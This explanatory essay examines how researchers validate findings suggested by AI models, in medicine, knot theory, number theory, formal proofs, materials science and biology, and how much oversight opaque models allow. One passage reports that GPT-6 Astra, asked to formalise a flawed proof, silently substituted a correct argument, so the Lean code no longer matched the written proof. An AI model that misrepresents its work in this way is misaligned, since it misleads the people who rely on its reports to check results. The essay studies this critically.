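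These detectors are now of historical interest, but the way their makers collected the data is still a risk in studying any rare or new disease, because researchers often have to gather cases wherever they can find them.

### What settled each case

| Case | Most decisive evidence | Main question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length and Alzheimer's | None yet; the second cohort is encouraging but small | Does the signal come from the disease, another illness, age or blood handling? |
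| Antibiotics | Experiments on bacteria and mice | Is the class safe and effective in people? |
| Sex and the retina | Hypotheses retested on new images | How much of the network's accuracy do the traits explain? |
| Race and X-rays | Changed image settings, for part of the signal | What produces the rest? |
| COVID-19 detectors | New hospitals and edited markers | What other shortcuts did the networks use? |

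The antibiotic researchers had an advantage because they could test their claim about what a compound does by giving it to infected mice. Nobody can change a person's DNA fragments and wait to see whether Alzheimer's follows. But fragment length doesn't have to cause the disease to be useful in a blood test. A large new cohort could be enough to validate it for diagnosis, if the cohort included people with the illnesses doctors might confuse with Alzheimer's.

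New cohorts were decisive for the COVID-19 detectors because disease was no longer linked to image source in the other hospitals' data. They were less informative in the race study, because race may still have been linked to image settings at the other hospitals. Lotter could investigate that link only by changing the settings. In each case, the useful test depended on which false explanation most needed ruling out, and in the race study two years passed before someone tested that explanation thoroughly.

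These five cases can't show how often patterns from models lead to true findings. Researchers tend to publish a pattern if it leads somewhere or fails in an instructive way, and companies have an additional reason to publicise successes. Most patterns that researchers drop are probably never published. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to list every candidate before testing and report what happened to each. Delavari and colleagues did this for their 14 hypotheses, and Kendiukhov counted the failures as well as the successes of the single-cell models. The share of successes was much higher in the retinal study than in the single-cell study, but neither figure is much use for predicting how another project will turn out.

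## Patterns in mathematics, where a finding can be proved

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a finding, whereas researchers who study patients can only gather more evidence for theirs. A proof covers every case, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever compute. It also doesn't depend on the model that suggested the idea, so it remains valid even if the attribution method that led someone to the statement misdescribed the network.

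### A conjecture about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string, and two loops are the same knot if someone could turn one into the other without cutting the string. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the string moves. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry, and mathematicians knew of few links between the two kinds. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Nature, 2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used a neural network to look for such a link.

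They chose the signature as their algebraic invariant. Every knot is the edge of some surface, as a wire loop is the edge of a soap film. How loops on this surface link with each other determines a symmetric matrix of whole numbers, and the signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. For the trefoil, the simplest knot, one such matrix has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2.

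The geometric invariants exist for hyperbolic knots, which include nearly all the knots in standard tables. The space around such a knot has a natural geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. This geometry gives the space a definite volume and gives a tube around the string a definite shape, which two numbers describe. The longitudinal translation, λ, is the length of a path along the string. The meridional translation, μ, describes a path once around the string, and is a complex number because it records both the path's length and its direction relative to the first path.

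The researchers trained the network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of held-out knots, which was strong evidence that the signature and the invariants were related. Attribution then showed that the predictions depended mostly on λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network that received only these three numbers did almost as well.

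The attribution scores didn't supply a formula. The mathematicians on the team found one by combining the three numbers into a quantity they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Here K is the knot and Re means the real part. With the invented values λ = 20 and μ = 1 + 2i, λ/μ is 4 − 8i and the slope is 4. In the data, the slope was usually close to twice the signature, so this knot would probably have a signature of about 2. The team conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

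|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature and vol is the volume.

This conjecture is false, although it held for several large collections of knots. The team found counterexamples by twisting strands of a knot around each other many times. A full twist in three strands that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9 and twice the signature by about −8. Each further twist therefore widens the gap between them by about 1, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. For any choice of c₁ and c₂, enough twists make the gap larger than the conjecture allows.

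The corrected version, which the team proved for every hyperbolic knot, is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³

The new term, inj(K), is the injectivity radius. It is roughly half the length of the shortest closed path in the space around the knot, excluding the region close to the string. Heavy twisting creates a very short closed path, which makes the right-hand side large enough for the inequality to hold for the counterexamples. But a bound this large gives little information about the signature of heavily twisted knots.

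Testing on more held-out data of the same kind might never have exposed the mistake, since heavily twisted knots are probably rare in any ordinary collection. But the mathematicians could construct the knots most likely to break their rule, whereas a doctor who suspects that a rule fails for some unusual kind of patient has to wait for such patients to appear.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

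In the second case, people found the pattern while trying to understand why a classifier worked so well. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Number theorists want to know how many of these solutions consist of whole numbers or fractions. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many such solutions, and a curve of higher rank has infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the infinite part.

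The rank can be hard to compute, but it is easy to count solutions modulo a prime p, where arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. The count gives the number

aₚ = p + 1 − (number of solutions modulo p)

The equation y² = x³ − x has seven solutions (x, y) modulo 5. Mathematicians also count one "point at infinity", which makes eight, so a₅ = 6 − 8 = −2.

Number theorists already expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions modulo p on average, and so a lower aₚ. But when He, Lee and Oliver gave lists of these numbers to standard classifiers, the classifiers separated curves by rank with an accuracy above 97%, which was unexpectedly good. In *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022), they and Pozdnyakov looked for the reason by plotting averages. They took all curves of one rank whose conductors lay in a narrow range, such as 7,500 to 10,000, and averaged aₚ over these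 curves for each prime. (The conductor is a whole number that measures how complicated a curve's arithmetic is.)

The averages rose and fell in waves. They started above zero for rank 0 and below zero for rank 1, and the two sets of waves were roughly mirror images. The researchers named the waves murmurations, after the shifting shapes of a flock of starlings. The waves get longer as the conductor grows, so averaging over curves with very different conductors would have blurred them.

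The plot showed a wave-like pattern in the curves, but it did not show whether the classifiers used it. This hardly mattered to number theorists, who could study the pattern without the classifiers.

Zubrilina proved in 2023 that murmurations exist for a large family of modular forms, a type of highly symmetric function, and gave an exact formula for the waves. Every elliptic curve over the rational numbers corresponds to a modular form, but these forms are a tiny minority of the family, so a theorem about the family's average doesn't apply to them alone. Other mathematicians have proved versions for further families, in some cases by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. For elliptic curves, Sawin and Sutherland proposed an explicit formula in 2025, with the curves in a different order, and proved a related theorem. The formula was still a conjecture. It agrees well with a large amount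 of data, but the knot case is a good reason not to treat such agreement as proof.

### How a proof checker works

People wrote the proofs about knots and modular forms, and other specialists could read them. AI systems now produce proofs that are too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time, so mathematicians increasingly rely on proof checkers. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which an author states a theorem and writes its proof as code. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows, under fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, or add new axioms, so reviewers look for both.

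If a proof passes Lean's check, it doesn't matter how a model found it or how many flawed attempts came first. But as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody has to check that this statement is the intended one. For example, someone trying to refute Fermat's Last Theorem might write "there are whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³". Lean would accept a proof that uses 0, 1 and 1. That proof is valid, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is only about positive numbers.

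Checking the statement is easier if other people have already written it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude, and the formal version has about 17 million lines. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Other programs checked the proof, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

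Specialists can also compare the statement with the problem without following the proof. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Five outside physicists checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they admitted to not fully understanding the 1,147-page written proof.

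Mathematicians can therefore be certain that a result is true without understanding why. Alpöge conceded that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Mathematicians had assumed the Riemann hypothesis for generations, and many wanted a proof mainly to learn why it was true.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that blow-up is possible. An unreleased model found the written proof in about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check the Lean version.

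The wording of the statement matters here too. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the official problem has four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof. In OpenAI's result, a smooth outside force drives the fluid, which leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. At the time, nobody outside their team had checked the paper, and they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

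Mathematicians who looked at OpenAI's proof in September thought it was technically correct but had learned little from it. One told NPR that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed a further problem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*: the Lean proof and the written proof are different arguments.

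They give a simple example of how this can happen. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. It is true that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a translation into Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, p is 1, but the wrong factorisation gives −1. The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors. A user who checked only that Lean accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

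One estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper bounds the output of an operation using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorems use five, which makes them weaker. Bastounis and colleagues trace the difference to the proofs, which both add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair k of whole numbers. The paper's terms shrink like 1/|k|³, fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof's terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires an extra derivative. A second estimate, about pressure, differs between the paper and the Lean version in both form and method.

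None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about it. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But the paper's chain of lemmas remains unchecked, and other mathematicians may want to use those lemmas for different problems. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

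The body that awards the prize says the problem appears to be solved but that its review will take time, according to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor de que la IA*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize money. As of early December 2026, no completed review of the written proof appears to be public.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and warns that some of the results without a formal proof may contain errors.

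The first errors became known within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Infobae credits outside experts with noticing the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

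A Lean proof can't show that a result is new, either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to a report reposted on SoylentNews, GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed. It is often harder to tell whether a result is new. OpenAI published another collection of results in August 2026, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

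Software also cannot decide whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they seem too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. One person's reading of 30 manuscripts is not enough to judge the whole collection, but Buzzard would still have had to pick out the relevant ones if every proof had been perfect.

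Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often it succeeds or on what kinds of problems. The total of 4,000 doesn't provide a success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI selected what to release.

### Why data are different

A finding about patients always depends on how somebody selected, treated and measured them. The signature of a knot follows from a definition, so clerical errors and doctors' decisions don't affect it. The choice of knots for the collections did help a false conjecture survive, but the theorem no longer depends on that choice because it also covers the knots nobody sampled.

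The numbers in the 2015 pneumonia model are enough to prove that it lowers the score of every patient with asthma. But it's impossible to prove that those patients survived more often because of intensive care, since the records don't show what would have happened without that care, and other explanations could fit the same records.

Proofs about data therefore begin with an assumption about where the data came from. For example, if researchers assign a treatment at random, and treating one patient doesn't affect another, then

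E[Y | treated] − E[Y | untreated] = average effect of the treatment

where E[Y | treated] is the expected outcome among treated patients. Lean could check the proof of this theorem. It could not check whether staff at a particular hospital followed the random assignments, or quietly moved the sickest patients into the treated group. To find out, someone has to examine the records or talk to the staff. In the Alzheimer's study, no theorem about fragment lengths could show whether the patients' blood had stood longer than the controls' before processing.

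The first knot conjecture also had to hold with the same two constants for every hyperbolic knot, so one series of increasingly twisted knots was enough to refute it. Most medical findings are about averages, so one person with Alzheimer's and ordinary DNA fragments would not refute one. Researchers have to decide how many exceptions are too many, which depends on their sample and how they plan to use the finding.

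Even a very large set of predictions can remain in dispute when no proof is possible. Google DeepMind announced that a model had generated more than two million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 seemed promising enough to make in a laboratory. La Opinión reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a random sample and found no truly novel compounds; many were adaptations of known materials. DeepMind rejects the criticism and points out that swapping a single atom has produced many useful materials. The two sides partly disagree about what "new" should mean, but chemists can learn whether a particular crystal is stable and useful only by making it.

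## How researchers check AI findings in practice

Models in many fields now suggest candidates faster than people can test them. No laboratory can make and test 380,000 predicted crystals, for example. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

### A survey of 637 researchers

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The study is a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also covers more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models.

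Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. According to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, nearly three quarters said AI saved them time. They spent almost 30% of the saved time producing more research, about 20% on experiments and data collection, and about 20% on harder problems.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the people who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

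About 44% of survey respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Physical experiments and data collection were the biggest constraint for 24% of respondents, and for 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering. DeepTech illustrates the problem with an imaginary laboratory that used to have ten good ideas a month and test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 but the number of tests only to ten, 90 ideas go untested each month.

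These figures are the researchers' own estimates. Nobody timed them or compared them with a similar group working without AI, so the seven hours are a guess about how long the same work would otherwise have taken. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory has lost staff or funding. Hall notes that the online panels the researchers came from may have included too many frequent AI users. With a random sample of this size, the 41% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the size of the error from the panels is unknown.

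Fifteen of the study's 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and Google sells AI models, which is a good reason to want independent confirmation of the time savings. The conflict of interest is less of a worry for the results on checking and backlogs, because they are less flattering to the product. Another survey, cited in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), was less positive. In 2025, 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, but only 27% thought they had enough training in them, and only 22% of those in the United States expected the tools to improve the quality of their work. Both surveys can be right, because a tool can save time without making the work better.

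The size of the backlog also doesn't show whether its hypotheses are any good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined their quality, although he suspected many were worth considering.

The effort required to check findings may already influence what people study. Nearly half of the researchers said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, which DeepTech describes as projects with plenty of data and clear ways to judge the result. Anthropic observes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics.

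### Informal checks

The survey measured how long people spend on checking, but not how many errors they catch. Some evidence on how people check comes from programming. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two German organisations, 43.2% of whom used AI to write code. It also cites interviews with 14 scientists who programmed with AI. Most of their checks were informal: they ran the code and looked at the output, read the code line by line, or asked the tool for an explanation.

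Running the code reveals crashes and absurd results, but a plausible wrong number can go unnoticed. Asking the tool for an explanation may help even less. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations made volunteers much more confident but hardly more accurate.

Informal checking can be careful. Many scientists also compare their results with the mathematics behind the code or with physical experiments, and someone who knows roughly what the answer should be will often notice a mistake. This safeguard is weakest for new patterns, because nobody knows what the right answer is.

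Researchers can also use AI to check published work. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and Marcoci had teams assess whether published social science was reproducible. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but did not outperform teams working without it.

### Leakage in published research

An informal check can easily miss data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training process. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) investigated how common leakage is in published research by collecting reviews in which specialists had already reported errors in their own fields. They found 22 such reviews from 17 fields, covering 294 affected papers.

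They have since extended the list. The version on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Some of the larger reviews are:

| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 |
| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
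| Radiology | 62 | 16 |
| Genomics | 41 | 23 |

Kapoor and Narayanan call their 2023 total a lower bound. Different fields use different words for the same mistake, which makes reviews hard to find, and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The total therefore doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole. Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they covered, and in those reviews 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) were affected. But people probably review mostly fields where they already suspect a problem, so the share in all research that uses machine learning could be much lower.

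The count also uses a broad definition of leakage. It includes models that had no separate test set and models that relied on information they should not have had. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients were taking drugs for it. The definition also covers test sets that don't match the claim. One study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but tested its model on other observations of the patients used in training. Such an error means that the evidence is weaker than it looked, or that the claim holds in fewer circumstances. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that it doesn't make the claim false.

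Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars to find out how much leakage can change a conclusion. A search produced 124 papers, of which 12 made predictions, tested them on separate data, and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models predicted civil war better than logistic regression. The researchers found leakage in all four and no errors in the other eight. After they corrected the errors, the advantage of the complex models essentially disappeared. In one paper, the gap in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

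If the errors were unrelated to the claims, the chance of four errors falling on exactly those four papers would be 1 in 495. One likely reason for the match is that a complex model can exploit leaked information more fully than a simple one. Another may be that a striking result is easier to publish, so an error that produces one is more likely to reach a journal.

All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and according to Princeton University, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers alone. In one case, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which a reviewer would have needed the code to see. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage when they submit a paper. This would force them to state their reasoning, but reviewers still couldn't verify the answers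 without the code and data. In some fields, neither authors nor reviewers know enough about machine learning to spot subtler cases of leakage.

Besides the problem of leakage, nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. In one study, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Its model scored 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

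### How many findings that pass a test are true?

Even a good test passes some false findings, and the more false candidates it is given, the more it passes. Suppose a project produces 1,000 candidate findings, of which 100 are true. If the test has a sensitivity of 80%, it will pass 80 of the 100 true candidates. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it will also pass 45 of the 900 false ones. Of the 125 candidates that pass, 64% are true.

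The general formula is

share true among those that pass = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of candidates that are true, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. If only 1% of the 1,000 candidates are true, the test passes 8 true ones and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of those that pass are true. The test is exactly as good as before.

Testing more ideas can make published findings less reliable. If the project starts using AI and produces 10,000 candidates, but all the extra ones are false, the same 80 true findings pass, along with 495 false ones instead of 45. If AI also produced more true candidates, the project would make more real discoveries, but the share of findings that are true would still fall unless true candidates increased as fast as false ones.

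Leakage raises the false-positive rate, so a smaller share of the findings that pass are true. If leakage let through 20% of the false candidates in the original project, or 180 of them, only 31% of the findings that passed would be true.

A second test on new data helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Of the 80 true and 45 false findings, 64 true ones and about two false ones would pass again, so 97% of the remaining findings would be true. If only 1% of candidates are true at the start, 72% of those that pass both tests would be true. But a second test often has the same faults as the first, such as staff handling patients' blood differently from controls'.

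The value of p is usually unknown. A laboratory could estimate it by testing a random sample of its backlog, including ideas that look weak, but few would want to use scarce experiments this way. Codreanu told Gamble that AI might help by scoring hypotheses on qualities such as feasibility, novelty and expected value. Testing only the highest-scoring hypotheses would raise p if they were more likely to be true. But giving too much weight to feasibility could push a laboratory towards ideas that are easy to test and not very interesting.

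### True, new, and whose?

A reviewer has to establish whether a finding is true, whether it is new, and who or what produced it. These questions are separate, since a hypothesis that repeats a textbook would probably be true but not new. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) showed scientists hypotheses related to their own papers, some taken from the papers and some written by AI, and asked them to rate separately how new each one was, how feasible it was to test, and how likely it was to be true.

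Google credits its tool GNoME with finding 2.2 million new crystals, and the argument over them is largely about novelty. Cheetham and Seshadri found nothing truly novel in the sample they examined, while DeepMind argued that small variants of known materials are useful.

Both sides can be right, as gallium arsenide and gallium phosphide show. The two have the same arrangement of atoms and differ in one element, but gallium arsenide diodes emit infrared light, while gallium phosphide diodes can emit green light. An engineer would count these as two materials, while a chemist looking for unfamiliar structures might count them as one. The disagreement matters most for the total of 2.2 million, which sounds much less impressive if most of the entries are substitutions that a chemist could have listed without a model.

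A sample also can't show that the whole collection contains nothing novel. If the chemists had examined a hypothetical 100 structures and found no novel ones, up to about 3% of the collection could still be novel, or more than 11,000 of the 380,000 most promising structures. Finding them would take a lot of work, though.

The dispute over an enzyme system raises all three questions. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a new molecular biology laboratory and its first discovery. In the laboratory, Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them. According to *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), a system of 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this particular pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing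 technology CRISPR.

Anyone with the same DNA sequences can check whether the pattern is there. It is harder to find out what the enzyme system does and whether people could use it, which requires laboratory work. One biologist objected in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. CRISPR became important because people worked out what it did and learned to control it, so the comparison with CRISPR seems premature.

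The claim of novelty is also in doubt. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A search of published papers can miss unpublished work, so Anthropic could have believed that the pattern was new. But if another group had already found it, the agents were not the first, even if they found it independently.

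The Copenhagen group gave its findings to Claude, but that doesn't prove that the agents used them. Someone would have to check whether the group's conversations with Claude were in the model's training data or in the material the agents could read, which probably requires Anthropic's own records. If the agents did have access to the findings, the group deserves credit for part of the discovery. Otherwise, its work is useful confirmation that the pattern is real, because two teams found it separately.

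Reviewers rarely have such records. In 2025, an AI system called Carl, made by the company Autoscience Institute, wrote four papers for an AI conference, with varying amounts of human input. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that the reviewers, who didn't know the papers came from an AI system, accepted three of them. Blind review hides who wrote a paper so that reviewers judge only the work, and acceptance is not evidence of who did what.

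Knowing where a finding came from can also help a reviewer judge whether it is true. A person who proposes one hypothesis after months of reading has usually discarded the others for a reason. A system of agents may have examined thousands of patterns and reported the most striking one, so that pattern is more likely to be a coincidence. Without a record of how many patterns the system examined, a reviewer can't tell how surprising the reported one is.

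## What human oversight of model-derived conclusions can rest on

People who review a model's findings often can't see how the model reached them. One response is to accept no such findings at all. The argument for this has two premises:

1. To accept a conclusion responsibly, someone has to check it.
2. To check a conclusion, someone has to know how the model reached it.

Nobody knows how an opaque model reaches its conclusions, so on this argument nobody can responsibly accept them.

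In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person who doesn't know every step that matters for justifying its result. They point out that this can happen when a computer generates and discards steps faster than anyone can follow, or when the full list of steps is too long for anyone to check. Neural networks add a further difficulty because people generally can't say what rule a network's weights carry out, as Duede explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022).

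### Can a reliable process replace the check?

Durán and Formanek question the first premise. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a person's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The theory adapts an older one by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a machine reliably makes good coffee, you can expect the next cup to be good without knowing how the machine works.

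Goldman's theory doesn't require the person to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek consider this too lenient for science and require researchers to give reasons for trusting their methods. They accept four kinds of reason:

- verification and validation, which test whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result;
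- a record of past successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

A weaker form of the first premise still holds. Someone has to check the process, but not each conclusion, just as most people use a thermometer without checking each reading.

The theory fits learned models less well than the computer simulations that Durán and Formanek had in mind. Modelers choose a simulation's equations, so they can verify that the program solves them. No one chooses the rule that a neural network learns, so verification can show that the training program ran as intended but not that it produced the right rule.

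A model's reliability also depends on what it is used for. The 2015 pneumonia model's good record with hospital patients was no reason to trust its predictions about patients sent home. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain of checks ends, since every method for testing reliability has to be reliable too.

### Checking a conclusion from outside the model

Duede rejects the second premise for the large class of cases in which a model's output merely suggests an idea. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people establish whether it is true. Duede argues that opacity matters only when people treat the output itself as the claim to be justified, because they can justify a suggested idea by other means. The knot theorem is the clearest example, since its proof doesn't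 mention the network.

His second example, from geophysics, is a network that researchers trained to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared its predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs, so nobody knows whether the network represents them. Duede argues that this doesn't matter, because a revised theory has to be justified by its agreement with physics and with real aftershocks.

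In 2019, Mignan and Broccardo reported in Nature that a model with a single unit and two adjustable numbers predicted the aftershocks as well as the network did. The result makes the network look less impressive, but it doesn't weaken Duede's argument, since geophysicists can test the three quantities whichever model drew attention to them.

The mathematicians used attribution to find the three important inputs to the knot network, which could count as looking inside it. Duede argues that attribution only saved time, because they could have tried different combinations of inputs instead. This is a good argument when the list of inputs is short. But the Alzheimer's study had 2,478 candidate measures, which form about 2.5 billion possible groups of three, so in practice such a search would need some guidance. A misleading model can also waste years of experiments, even if no one accepts a false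 finding, because there are too few laboratories to test every idea.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, goes further and argues that even when people want to understand the world with a model, the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. Everyone can follow the rules, but they show only how segregation could arise. To learn whether it did arise this way in a real city, researchers had to study why people moved.

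Sullivan then compares networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as harmless or as melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Another classifies people as gay or straight from their photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it had an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. The high scores therefore did little to support the theory.

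The comparison is persuasive, although opacity and link uncertainty are harder to separate than Sullivan suggests. Evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer doesn't show that the network uses the mole's appearance. It might use a ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles. Researchers have to find out what the network uses before they can gather evidence for the right link, and interpretability methods can help with that. Peters (2024) makes a similar point in *Living with Uncertainty*, arguing that common explanation methods give researchers ways to check a classifier's decisions. This is a reply to the philosopher Koskinen, who holds that explanations of a model don't give researchers what they need to judge whether a result is valid.

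### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Suppose a model predicts well and an interpretability method describes it correctly. Many scientists would then expect the description to tell them how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it doesn't, however good the model and the explanation are. They write the relationship as

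f ← h* ← g*

where f is the real phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Testing reliability compares the outputs of h* with those of f. Testing faithfulness compares g* with h*. Neither test compares the internal workings of h* with the causes at work in f.

They support this with three cases. The easiest case is the COVID-19 detectors that relied on markers at the edge of an X-ray, because the link between marker and disease did not hold at new hospitals. The detectors' explanations described the markers and the cloudy areas of the lung in the same way. People could tell that the markers were spurious only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

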